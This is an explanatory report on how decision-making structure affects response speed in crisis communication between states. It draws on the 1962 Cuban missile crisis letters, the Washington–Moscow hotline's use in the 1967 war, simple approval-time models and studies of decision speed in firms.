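# How decision-making structure affects response speed in crisis communication between states

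## What is a crisis channel, and where does the time go between a message and its answer?

A crisis channel is a means of communication that two governments set up in advance, so that either can explain, ask or warn before the other acts on a mistaken reading of events. Some are hotlines, which are standing direct links between two governments or militaries by text, voice or video. The best known is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. Many states also have notification agreements, which commit them to tell another state about specified events, such as missile launches or accidents, often in a fixed format. Both are meant to get an explanation to the other side before it has to decide whether to use force. Whether the explanation arrives in time depends partly on the equipment and partly on how each government decides what to say. Even with the same equipment, an official who can answer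 on the spot may reply much faster than a body that must first agree on a written text.

### Kinds of channel

Crisis channels differ mainly in whom they connect. Leader-to-leader hotlines connect heads of government, at least nominally. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the Soviet Union agreed to lines with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967, after opening one with the United States, and China opened its first, with Russia, in May 1998. Defence lines connect ministries. The United States and China agreed on one, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Other lines connect military commanders. India and Pakistan have linked the heads of their military operations since 1971, and *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) also lists "deconfliction" lines between American and Russian forces, one for Syria and another for the war in Ukraine.

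Some channels go to an office or duty officer rather than to a named leader or general. A 1987 agreement created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, continuously staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange formatted notifications under arms control and similar agreements. The centers are separate from the hotline but use similar equipment. A point of contact is simpler. It is the named office or duty officer that receives messages for a state, and it may need only a telephone number and an e-mail address.

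Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, distinguishes leaders' lines from lower-level lines by purpose. Leaders' lines exist to manage a crisis already under way, while most lower-level lines exist to prevent one by containing an incident before it reaches the leaders. The speed of a reply depends on how far the end of the line is from the decision unit, the person or body whose agreement a reply requires. A duty officer may pick up within seconds but have no power to say anything of substance unless they hold delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to send or answer certain messages without asking.

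### The letter of 26 October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual starting case, because the two governments had no direct line and the times of several messages survive. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisers had photographic evidence that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island on 22 October. Over the following week, he and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained largely by letter through their embassies. *Embassy Moscow* (Mullins, 2013) quotes the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, on a week spent receiving, translating, encoding and dispatching a dozen major messages. The coded text then travelled over ordinary commercial circuits. A 1963 *New York Times* article, reproduced on the blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007), gave the usual delivery time as "hours". Soviet arrangements were no better,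 if *The Secret Deal*, a popular retelling by Awesome Stories, is right that the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to call a Western Union bicycle messenger to collect a secret telegram.

The most important message in the story of the hotline is Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which offered a way out of the crisis. The heading of the embassy's cable, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), shows that a messenger brought the Russian text to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time. The sequence below combines that time with the State Department's times of receipt and uses a seven-hour difference between the two capitals.

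| Washington time | Event | Time since handover |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, 9:43 a.m. | Messenger hands the Russian text to the US embassy in Moscow | 0 |
| 12 noon | Embassy dates its telegram containing an English translation | 2 h 17 min |
| 6:00 p.m. | First section reaches the State Department | 8 h 17 min |
| 9:00 p.m. | Last section arrives | 11 h 17 min |
| 27 October, 10:00 a.m. | Radio Moscow broadcasts a second letter with a new demand | 24 h 17 min |
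| 8:05 p.m. | State Department cables Kennedy's reply | 34 h 22 min |

Accounts of the crisis disagree about the delay, but most of the disagreement disappears when their figures are matched to the intervals in the table. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed technical history, says that Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the letter, which fits the interval from handover to the last section. 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* gives six hours as the typical delivery time for official messages in the crisis, and nearly 12 hours for this letter, which ran to some 3,000 words. Six hours is also the gap between the noon dateline and the arrival of the first section, so some writers may have taken the figure from there, though this is a guess. Time reported in 1963 that some exchanges took as long as seven hours. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) gives "more than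 12 hours" for processing the letter, which could include work in Washington after the last section arrived. In *Black Saturday* (2022), a JFK Library podcast episode, the historian Serhii Plokhy puts the upper limit for a diplomatic letter at 24 hours.

The slow route delayed the letter and also obscured when it had been written. On 27 October Kennedy's advisers could not agree whether Khrushchev had written it before or after a message to the acting UN Secretary-General, U Thant, and someone had to work out the order from the delivery times. By then the Soviet leadership had broadcast a further letter on the radio to avoid waiting for translation and telegraph, as JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* explains. Kennedy read its main demand, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, aloud from a news ticker when he and his advisers were already meeting to discuss the previous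 night's offer.

Of the 34 hours between the handover of the letter and Kennedy's reply, the letter was in transit for about 11 and in Washington for the other 23. Some of those 23 hours were overnight, and some were spent working out what the second letter meant. Much of the rest went to committee work. The advisers met at 10 a.m. and had a draft reply from Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Kennedy left to see a group of state governors who had been waiting for half an hour. The advisers arranged to meet without him at the State Department at 2:30 p.m. and with him again at 4 p.m., when they also had a competing draft from Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. Kennedy approved a revised text, which went out at 8:05 p.m.

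The next day provides a cleaner test, because transmission took almost no time and the two sides had stopped disagreeing. Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw the missiles at about 9 a.m. Washington time on 28 October. Kennedy wrote in his reply that he was "replying at once", although the official text had not yet reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House released the reply at 4:35 p.m., about seven and a half hours after the broadcast. The reply also had to explain why an American aircraft had strayed over Soviet territory the day before, and someone in Washington had to establish those facts first.

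### What the 1963 agreement changed

The strategist Thomas Schelling had proposed a direct line in 1958, four years before the crisis. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had also campaigned for one, reportedly against the objections of soldiers and diplomats who did not want the president dealing with Moscow without their knowledge. The resistance gave way after October 1962. An American working paper of 12 December 1962, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, proposed reserving the link for emergencies moving too fast for "normal consultative procedures". The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum on the link in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

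The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) requires each government to keep its end of the link working continuously and to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message from the other. It does not require a reply, let alone set a deadline for one. An annex specifies a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and four sets of teleprinters that each side must give the other. The cable needed a backup, since a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each later cut it by accident.

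The link opened on 30 August 1963. It carried only text, a choice that gave leaders time to read before they answered. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), an American message began with a call to the Pentagon, where staff typed it into a teletype machine, encoded it and sent it, and it reached Moscow within minutes. Each side wrote in its own language. The cipher machines came from Norway and combined the text with a random key on punched tape, which the operators destroyed after use. Couriers brought the tapes to the embassies, so the link still depended on the diplomatic route for its keys.

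The American terminal was in the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* describes six teams of two working eight-hour shifts, each under a commissioned officer who served as presidential translator; civilians staffed the Soviet end. When a real message came in, the staff locked the doors and answered directly to the president instead of to the general or admiral in charge of the center, which removed a layer of command between the staff and the president. But the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, did not discover until 1967 that the line didn't end at the White House, and he then ordered a connection.

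By a rough calculation, the teletype could have saved a little over eight hours in delivering Khrushchev's letter. It ran at 66 words a minute, so a letter of 3,000 words would have taken about 45 minutes to send. The embassy had needed at most 2 hours 17 minutes to translate the letter and prepare the telegram. At that pace Washington would have had a complete English text about three hours after Moscow began typing, and sooner if the translators had started on the first page while the rest was still printing. If Kennedy and his advisers had still taken 23 hours, the wait for a reply would have fallen from 34 hours to about 26, or by roughly a quarter. They might have answered sooner with only one Soviet offer in front of them, but this estimate leaves out any change in the bargaining.

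### The stages of a reply

Response latency is the time from sending a message to its answer. Dividing it into stages is useful because different remedies work on different stages. Two more stages come before the message exists and are not strictly part of response latency, but they can use up the time in which an explanation would have helped.

| Stage | What has to happen | Effect of the 1963 link |
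|---|---|---|
| Noticing the event | Officials learn that something has happened and that it matters | None |
| Permission to send | Someone with authority agrees to contact the other side | None |
| Transmission | Staff encode, send and decode the text | Hours become minutes |
| Translation | Linguists put the text into the reader's language | Moves to the receiving end, with translators on every shift |
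| Delivery to the decision unit | The text travels from the terminal to whoever must decide | Shorter, but dependent on each government's internal arrangements |
| Deliberation | The decision unit establishes facts and settles a position | None |
| Drafting | Somebody writes the reply | None |
| Clearance | Each office or person entitled to object approves the text | None, unless leaders bypass the usual offices |
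| Return | The reply makes the same journey back | Hours become minutes |

October 1962 provides examples of most of the delays in the table that faster equipment did not shorten. At the noticing stage, the White House learned only hours later that a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba. The need for permission to send could stop a message altogether. On 17 October the diplomat Charles Bohlen urged a private letter to Khrushchev before any military step, and several advisers supported the idea. Mullins writes that it failed when Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, concluded that Khrushchev would turn any such letter to his own advantage. Ten days later Kennedy declined to approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the loss of an aircraft. A faster line would not have helped in either case, because neither message reached an operator.

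The paperwork shows some of the drafting and clearance behind a message. Kennedy's letter of 23 October 1962 was revised by hand, and the version that the State Department cabled at 6:51 p.m. replaced an earlier telegram. A State Department telegram of 26 October, with guidance for the American mission at the United Nations, names one drafter and seven officials who cleared it, including Stevenson, for whom the instructions were intended. This was internal guidance rather than a reply to Moscow, but it shows how many people the department could involve in a single text at the height of a crisis.

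Satellite circuits shortened transmission again when they came into service in 1978. By the mid-1980s fax machines could send a page in seconds, and since 2008 the two governments have exchanged messages by secure e-mail. Each improvement saved less time than the one before. On a modern link, nearly all of the delay comes between delivery and return, when the number of people who must agree can affect how long it takes. The 23 hours that Khrushchev's letter spent in Washington are therefore more useful for studying decision-making structure than the 11 hours it spent in transit.

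### What counts as an answer

Response time depends on what counts as a reply. An acknowledgement confirms that a message has arrived and takes no position on its content. A substantive reply states facts, intentions or a position on behalf of the government. On the hotline's opening day, Washington sent a sentence containing every letter of the alphabet, and Moscow sent back a description of the sunset over the city. The exchange showed that the keys worked, and a duty officer could handle it without consulting anyone. Kennedy's letter of 27 October, by contrast, committed the United States to terms. Measuring response times for both kinds of message together would make almost any government look quick.

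Non-response occurs when a state refuses a call or never answers a message. North Korea stopped answering its lines with South Korea in February 2016, after the South closed a joint industrial park, and did not answer again until 3 January 2018. This gap of almost two years can't be treated as an ordinary reply time, and a researcher who collects only completed exchanges will leave it out and overestimate how responsive the channel was.

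Suppose two governments each receive ten urgent messages at the start of a 72-hour crisis. The first answers six of them after two hours each and ignores the other four. The second answers all ten after five hours each. If we average only the answered messages, the first government appears faster, at two hours against five. If we count each ignored message as a 72-hour wait, its average rises to (6 × 2 + 4 × 72) ÷ 10, or 30 hours, and even that is too low if the silence continued after the crisis. Statisticians call these waits censored because only their minimum length is known. A safer measure is the share of all messages answered by a given hour. At two hours, the first government has answered 60 percent and the second none. At five hours, the first is still at 60 percent and the second has reached 100.

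The error is more serious because governments do not ignore messages at random. The Arms Control Association notes that North Korea has tended to stop answering when tensions rise, so the missing cases come disproportionately from the periods the line is meant for. An average that leaves them out mainly describes how the channel performs in calmer weeks.

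## Why might a committee answer more slowly than one official, and when would it not?

A committee may be slower than one official because it has to wait for its slowest member and because any member may want the text changed. But a committee that can act on a majority doesn't have to wait for its slowest members, and a single official may be asleep, on an aircraft or reluctant to decide alone. Political scientists and economists have written a good deal about who must agree before an organisation can act, but most of this theory deals with what organisations decide, so its implications for speed have to be inferred.

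### Who has to agree

Hermann and Hermann (1989), in *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, start from the "ultimate decision unit", the person or body that can commit a government's resources and that others in the government can't readily overrule. This unit takes one of three forms. A predominant leader chooses alone and can silence opposition. A single group, such as a cabinet or a politburo, decides through face-to-face discussion. Multiple autonomous actors, such as the parties in a coalition, need each other's consent and have no higher body to settle their disputes.

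The decision unit, meaning the person or body that makes the decision, changes with the issue. An American president acts as a predominant leader when answering an unexpected question at a press conference, but needs the Senate to conclude a treaty. A junior office can also be the decision unit if its superiors have delegated a class of problems to it, as they do with a duty officer on a hotline.

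How fast a single group responds depends on whether its members can reach what Hermann and Hermann call prompt consensus. They expect this to be easier when the group is small, its members are loyal to it rather than to outside departments, they share the same information and one of them is dominant. They count consensus as prompt if it takes one meeting or a few sessions over a few days, which is a loose standard for a crisis. Several autonomous actors, by contrast, risk deadlock, especially if they deny each other's right to share power. *Foreign Policy by Coalition*, by Hagan, Everts and colleagues, lists compromise and anarchy as the other possible outcomes.

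A predominant leader may also respond slowly. Some leaders act on fixed convictions, while others first find out where colleagues and foreign governments stand, which presumably takes longer. President Kennedy seems to have been the second kind in October 1962. None of his advisers could have blocked a reply to Khrushchev, yet Khrushchev's letter of 26 October went unanswered for 23 hours after it reached Washington.

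Hermann and Hermann tested their scheme on 5,185 foreign policy events from 25 countries, excluding the United States, between 1959 and 1968. Specialists on each country supplied the information used to identify its decision units; for the Soviet Union these were Khrushchev until October 1964 and the Politburo afterwards. Single groups behaved with the most hostility and autonomous actors with the least. Hermann and Hermann measured hostility, commitment of resources and choice of instruments, so their study can't show which units were faster. They also inferred whether a group would reach prompt consensus, rather than observing it, from the specialists' answers to eight questions about such things as the group's size, loyalties and distribution of power.

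*People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Beasley 2001) later applied the scheme to 65 case studies, of which 26 involved predominant leaders, 24 single groups and 15 coalitions. The cases were chosen to include examples of each type of unit, so these figures don't show how common each type is.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the concept of "veto players", the individuals or bodies that must agree to a change of policy. His later book, *Veto Players*, argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their views diverge. The theory concerns whether policy changes and doesn't directly address how long a change takes, but it suggests that the delay will depend on the message. Veto players have little reason to block an acknowledgement, which leaves policy unchanged, but they all have a stake in the wording of a substantive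 reply that offers a concession, because it changes policy.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared hierarchies with polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a proposal must win approval at each level in turn. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve it, and a unit that rejects it passes it to the next. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, in which all members evaluate the proposal at once and a minimum number must approve. Sah and Stiglitz were mainly interested in errors, but they also ranked the three structures by delay. If delay grows with the number of evaluations that must be done in sequence, the committee is fastest, followed by the polyarchy and then the hierarchy.

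The usual complaint about committees may really be about hierarchies, since a text that goes from desk to desk for clearance is in a hierarchy even if a committee meets at the end. However, the members in this model want the same thing and differ only in judgement, whereas veto players may want different things. The ranking also leaves out the time members spend talking to each other. Sah and Stiglitz note that if each of *n* members needs time *r* to explain a view, the total is *nr* when everyone listens together and *n*(*n* − 1)*r* when they talk in pairs. With five members and six minutes each, that is half an hour in one room or two hours of separate telephone calls.

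### A model of approval time

A simple calculation can separate the effect of the approval rule from the effect of the number of officials. Suppose officials work independently and each takes an hour on average to approve a text, with times that follow an exponential distribution. Many approvals then come quickly and a few take very long, and an official who hasn't approved the text after an hour still needs another hour on average.

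If five officials read in sequence, their average times add up to 5 hours. If they all start together, approvals at first arrive five times as fast as they would from one person, so the first comes after 1/5 of an hour on average. Four people are then still reading, and the next approval takes a further 1/4 of an hour. The last takes a full hour, because by then everything depends on one person. For a rule that requires *k* approvals from *n* officials with an average time of *m* each, the expected wait is

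*m* × [1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)].

The sum has one term for each approval the rule requires. If all five must approve, the sum is 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or 2.28 hours. If any three of the five are enough, the sum stops after the third term, at 0.78 hours, which is less time than one official would take alone.

Suppose an official is unreachable a third of the time and, when unreachable, sees the text an average of 4 hours later. One official then takes an average of 1 + (1/3 × 4), or 2.33 hours, about as long as a unanimous committee of five who are always reachable. The last column of the table applies the same risk of absence to every member of each arrangement, assuming that absences are independent and that the extra waits are also exponential.

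| Who must approve | Mean hours, everyone reachable | Mean hours, each unreachable a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Either of two, reading at once | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Both of two, reading at once | 1.50 | 3.72 |
| Any three of five, reading at once | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| All five, reading at once | 2.28 | 6.24 |
| All five, reading in sequence | 5.00 | 11.67 |

The two rows for pairs show the effect of the rule most plainly. When absences are possible, the wait is about four times as long if both people must approve as it is if either can. Giving the official a deputy who may answer alone cuts the average wait from 2.33 hours to 0.94, although it doubles the number of people involved.

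Average response times can also hide a difference that matters in a crisis. The official who is sometimes unreachable and the five-member committee that is always reachable but must agree unanimously have nearly the same mean, but the official answers within an hour 45 percent of the time and the committee only 10 percent. After six hours, however, the official has still not answered in 10 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent for the committee. Which is preferable depends on how long the other side can wait.

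Sah and Stiglitz's ranking seems less secure when reading times vary. They in effect count a committee's work as one step, which would be right if all five members took exactly an hour and so finished together. In the exponential case, the committee needs 2.28 hours on average, and the additional 1.28 hours come entirely from waiting for slower readers. A polyarchy whose units each approve 80 percent of texts would need about 1.25 readings on average, or about 1.25 hours, so it would answer faster than the unanimous committee.

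The model's weakest assumption is that officials' response times are independent. Five officials in one capital tend to sleep at the same time, so none may be awake when a message arrives at 3 a.m., and extra members then help less than the table suggests. A night duty officer with delegated authority would help more. A meeting makes everyone read the message at once, which may narrow the gap between the slowest reader and the others.

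### When a reader wants changes

So far the officials have only approved drafts, but in practice they can also send them back. Suppose each official independently objects with probability 0.2, and any objection means a new draft that everyone must read again. A single official accepts a draft with probability 0.8, so clearance takes an average of 1/0.8, or 1.25, rounds. Five officials all accept the same draft with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so clearance takes an average of 1/0.8⁵, or about 3.05, rounds.

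If each round lasts until the slowest reader has finished, a committee of five that must agree unanimously needs, on average, 3.05 rounds of 2.28 hours each, or about 7 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for a single reader. If each redraft takes half an hour, redrafting adds about another hour to the committee's time.

Committees can avoid some of this delay. If the drafter withdraws the text at the first objection instead of collecting everybody's comments, the average time falls from 7 hours to 3.9 in a model where comments from one round don't prevent objections in the next. Majority rule also helps. A board that needs three approvals from five members can approve a draft despite two objections, and a draft passes 94 percent of its rounds.

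Redrafting also makes the size of the committee matter more. When every reader must approve the reply and none objects, going from five readers to ten raises the average wait only from 2.28 hours to 2.93. If each reader has a 5 percent chance of objecting, the wait rises from about 3 hours to 5, and at 20 percent it rises from 7 hours to 27. A large committee therefore adds little delay if its members agree or can outvote each other, but it becomes very slow when each member can restart the process and many are inclined to.

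The constant 20 percent chance of objection is probably too high for colleagues who share a goal, since a good revision should satisfy the person who asked for it. It may be too low where officials disagree about policy, because wording that satisfies one can provoke another. In the model, the greater distance between veto players that Tsebelis describes raises the probability of objection.

### What studies of firms have measured

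Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees in 1984 and 1985. Pairs of researchers interviewed each firm's chief executive and the executives immediately below, and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product, from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. These decisions took 1.5 to 4 months at the four faster firms and 6 to 18 months at the four slower ones.

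Eisenhardt found no pattern linking concentrated power to decision speed, although earlier writers had expected it to make decisions faster. One autocratic chief executive, at a firm she calls Alpha, worked alone on a product plan for most of a year. The whole team rejected it, and with the annual meeting approaching he imposed a different product without consulting anyone. The decision took 12 months. Eisenhardt argues that having the authority to decide does not stop people from procrastinating, because procrastination comes from anxiety, poor information and lack of time. The faster chief executives had an experienced adviser to talk to, and she thinks this gave them the confidence to act.

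The fast and slow teams did differ in their approval rule. All four fast teams used what one executive called "consensus with qualification". They tried to agree, and if they failed, the chief executive decided, often with the vice president most concerned. At a slow firm called Presidential, the executives held out for full agreement and argued for a year, until several opponents of the proposal had left the company. One of them said that "operating by consensus essentially gave everyone veto power". How teams ended conflict mattered for speed, but the amount of conflict had no clear link with it.

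The fast teams consulted everyone but gave no one a veto. A government could do the same by letting its leader settle the text if the committee has not agreed after two hours. In the approval model, the five-member committee that needs unanimity and redrafts its text would then take at most two hours instead of an average of seven, provided the leader was reachable and willing to choose.

Eisenhardt derived her propositions from the same eight firms that illustrate them, so they are hypotheses rather than test results. Larger surveys suggest the opposite about centralisation, the concentration of decision-making power in few hands. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994) used data from 151 firms to examine both structure and the traits of chief executives. It associated faster decisions with executives' cognitive ability, intuition,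 tolerance for risk and readiness to act. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. It applied structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships together, and concluded that centralisation and formal rules affected later growth and profit partly through decision speed.

*Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making* (Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in both surveys, centralised firms decided faster and firms with more formal policies and procedures decided more slowly. It also cites a computer simulation in which centralisation slowed decisions in environments that changed quickly but were simple enough to need little coordination.

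The surveys are better evidence of centralisation's average effect than Eisenhardt's eight cases, which are too few to reveal a moderate difference. But Baum and Wally's data came from chief executives, who may overrate the speed of decisions they control. The approval model also separates how many people take part from whether any of them can block a decision, while a measure of centralisation may combine the two.

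Kownatzki and colleagues studied how headquarters affected the speed of business units' decisions at five international companies. Units decided faster where headquarters set goals, rewarded results and took part in the decision process. They decided more slowly where it imposed a strategy. Penalties and attempts by headquarters to resolve conflicts made no difference. The nearest parallel in crisis communication is the difference between a government that tells its duty officers in advance what they may say and one that dictates each message, though a business unit has far more freedom than a duty officer.

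Whether deciding quickly helps is a separate question. Shepherd (2020) found few studies on it, with conflicting results. *Fast or Slow* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 127 studies, found that speed had a positive average effect of 0.21 on firm performance.

### From firms to governments

These results are hard to apply to governments because the time scales differ. The fastest decisions in Eisenhardt's study took six weeks, while a crisis reply may have to go out in an hour. When a decision takes several months, an executive's absence hardly matters, because the executive comes back in the meantime. The studies of firms therefore offer little evidence about delays caused by unavailable decision-makers, which may be the main cause of delay at night or when a leader is travelling.

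Governments also have vetoes that firms mostly lack. A chief executive can usually overrule or dismiss a vice president, but a coalition partner can bring down the government. Officials answering an armed adversary also have reasons for caution that a computer manufacturer does not. Hermann and Hermann expect a small, high-level group to take over in a crisis, so an organisation chart from ordinary times may show the wrong decision unit.

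The theory can still be tested against diplomatic records. If it is right, bodies whose leader or majority can settle a text should send substantive replies sooner than bodies of similar size that need unanimity. The difference should be much smaller for acknowledgements, as long as duty officers are authorized to send them. The number of drafts should predict how long a reply takes better than the number of readers does, and messages that make new commitments should go through more drafts than messages that report facts.

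If delays depend on whether decision-makers can be reached, replies should be slower when a message arrives at night in the receiving capital, though less so where a deputy may answer alone. A government that depends on one person should also have more very fast replies and more very long waits than a committee whose members are usually within reach.

The number of members should greatly affect response speed only in bodies that require unanimity and whose members often object. If larger bodies were consistently slower even when a majority could decide, there were few drafts and everyone could be reached, the model would be missing something, perhaps the time members spend talking to each other.

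## How quickly did Washington and Moscow answer each other on the hotline?

During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington took between 27 minutes and nearly five hours to answer Soviet messages on the hotline. Far fewer Soviet than American replies have usable times, but Moscow sent one in about half an hour and another in nearly eight hours.

The hotline's use during the 1967 war is the best documented because American staff typed the times of sending, receipt, translation and approval on their copies of the messages. The State Department later published these notes in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its documentary history of American diplomacy. They cover the line's first real test, since it had carried no substantive message before 5 June 1967, according to the department's *Editorial Note*.

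The fighting began that morning when Israel attacked Egypt's airfields, and soon spread to Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States was close to Israel, and both superpowers had warships in the Mediterranean. Over six days, President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged 20 messages. Simon and Simon (2017) point out in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Moscow began every exchange except one. Most of the replies that can be timed are therefore American.

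### Eight American replies

The table below combines the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* with those reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. All times are local to Washington. Response latency is the time between Moscow sending a message and Washington sending a substantive reply.

| Date | Sent from Moscow | Received in Washington | First oral translation | Reached Johnson | Johnson approved reply | Reply sent | Response latency |
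|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 7:47 a.m. | 7:59 | 8:05 | 8:15 | 8:47 | 8:57 | 1 h 10 min |
| 6 June | 5:34 a.m. | 5:43 | 5:50 | 5:50 | 10:03 | 10:21 | 4 h 47 min |
| 6 June | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 | 6:12 | 6:15 | 7:45 | 8:23 | 2 h 16 min |
| 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 | 8:29 | 8:34 | 11:00 | 11:18 | 3 h |
| 8 June | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 | 10:28 | 10:31 | 11:35 | 12:01 p.m. | 2 h 13 min |
| 10 June | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 | 9:00 | 9:05 | 9:30 | 9:39 | 51 min |
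| 10 June | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 | 10:00 | 10:05 | 10:50 | 10:58 | 1 h 14 min |
| 10 June | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 | 11:40 | 11:43 | 11:54 | 11:58 | 27 min |

The eight replies took just under 16 hours in total. About 70 percent of that time passed between Johnson receiving a message and approving an answer. Transmission from Moscow took 7 percent, and translation and delivery to the president took another 9. The remaining 14 percent passed after Johnson had approved the text and the staff only had to send it. On the evening of 6 June, this step took 38 minutes, for no recorded reason.

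Kosygin opened the first exchange by asking whether Johnson was standing by the machine. Johnson had been awake for hours when McNamara, the defense secretary, made his recorded call about the message at 7:57 a.m. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had told Johnson about the war at 4:35, and the two had spoken several times since. If anyone delayed waking Johnson, it was Rusk, the secretary of state, who had suggested waiting about an hour so that Rostow would have some facts to report. These times conflict with The Japan Times' *Even without a Cold War, the D.C.-Moscow link is still up* (2013), in which McNamara tries to reach the president at 7:15 and hears that he is asleep.

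At 8:15 Washington sent a holding message, which repeated a note from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and did not respond to what Kosygin had written. Johnson had agreed to the text by telephone shortly after 5 a.m., and the State Department had already sent it to the embassy in Moscow. It therefore went out on the hotline only 16 minutes after Kosygin's message arrived, while Johnson's own answer took another 42 minutes.

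The slowest reply came the next day. Kosygin's message reached Johnson at 5:50 a.m., seven minutes after the Pentagon received it, so the early hour caused almost no delay. Johnson met eight advisers from 6:40 to 8:54 and approved a reply at 10:03. Approval took eight times as long as it had for his reply of 5 June. *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* runs to about 460 words, compared with about 110 for the earlier reply. On 5 June Johnson had agreed that the fighting should stop and promised to support action at the United Nations, much as Rusk had in his note. This time he complained about the Soviet press, denied an Egyptian charge that American carrier aircraft had joined the attacks, restated the American position on the Strait of Tiran and asked Kosygin to support a particular resolution.

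The danger was greater on 10 June. Israeli forces had entered Syria, and Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would act, if necessary by military means, unless Israel stopped within hours. Two of Johnson's three replies that morning were faster than any he had sent earlier in the week. The threat was a reason to hurry, but it also helped that the advisers were together from 8:57 to 11:55, so nobody had to summon them for each new message.

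Part of the delay on 10 June came from checking facts. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, by then ambassador to Moscow, who was in the room. The advisers suspected that the Israelis were still advancing, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to find out through friendly governments that still had missions in Damascus. The advisers got part of the answer from television coverage of the Security Council, which showed that Israel had told the UN's general on the scene that it would accept his ceasefire arrangements. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whom Johnson had called back for the crisis, drafted a paragraph for the president with this news.

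### Johnson and his advisers

Johnson was "one official" in authority, since nobody else in the White House Situation Room could block a message he wanted to send, but he did not write the messages alone. The outgoing messages have no drafting information, and nobody kept minutes of the meetings that produced them, but Bundy described the process the following year. In his account, as reproduced by Jewish Virtual Library, there were "drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts", Rusk did much of the writing, and Johnson watched the texts closely. Bundy did not remember the advisers splitting into factions over the wording.

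This resembles the fast firms in Eisenhardt's study, where executives consulted widely but one person could decide. It also shows that a text can go through many drafts without a veto or even a serious quarrel. In the earlier redrafting model, a new draft was the result of an objection, but in 1967 many of the changes seem to have come from people who agreed on policy and wanted to improve the wording.

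The best record of the process is for 7 June. Kosygin's message reached Johnson at 8:34 a.m., and Rusk's draft reply is marked 10:10. Johnson discussed the wording of "some communication", presumably this one, with Rostow and Bundy for part of the time between 10:25 and 10:45, and approved the reply at 11:00. The draft therefore took 96 minutes and the revision took 50. The U.S. State Department notes that the final version was similar to the draft, so a smaller group of reviewers could have saved less than one of the three hours.

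The number of advisers doesn't explain the differences in speed. Four people joined Johnson on the morning of 5 June, and he approved a reply 32 minutes after the message reached him. Eight attended the long meeting on 6 June, when approval took more than four hours. But seven were present for at least part of the meeting on 10 June, when approvals took 25, 45 and 11 minutes. Eight replies in one week are too few to separate the effect of group size from the effects of danger, length and subject, but they show that a large group could work quickly when one person had the final say.

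The same meeting shows, on a small scale, how much depended on that person. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* gives Helms's account. While Johnson was briefly out of the room, McNamara asked the others whether the Sixth Fleet, the American force in the Mediterranean, should turn towards the eastern end of the sea. Thompson and Helms agreed, knowing that Soviet submarines would report the movement. Nobody gave the order until Johnson came back and approved it, and McNamara then picked up a telephone. The wait was short because Johnson was nearby. If he had been on an aircraft or out of contact, seven advisers who agreed with each other might have waited much longer.

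### Kosygin and the Politburo

Premier Kosygin signed the Soviet messages, but he did not have an American president's authority. Power lay with the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, where the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was at least as important as Kosygin. Brezhnev later told the party's Central Committee that the leadership had saved Damascus, according to the Wilson Center's *The Global Six-Day War*.

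Simon and Simon conclude that the Politburo probably discussed most or all of the hotline texts. They infer this because the leadership was collective, the crisis was serious and the Politburo was in session throughout the war. The inference is reasonable, but members may not have approved every sentence. They could have settled a position and left Kosygin and Gromyko to write the message.

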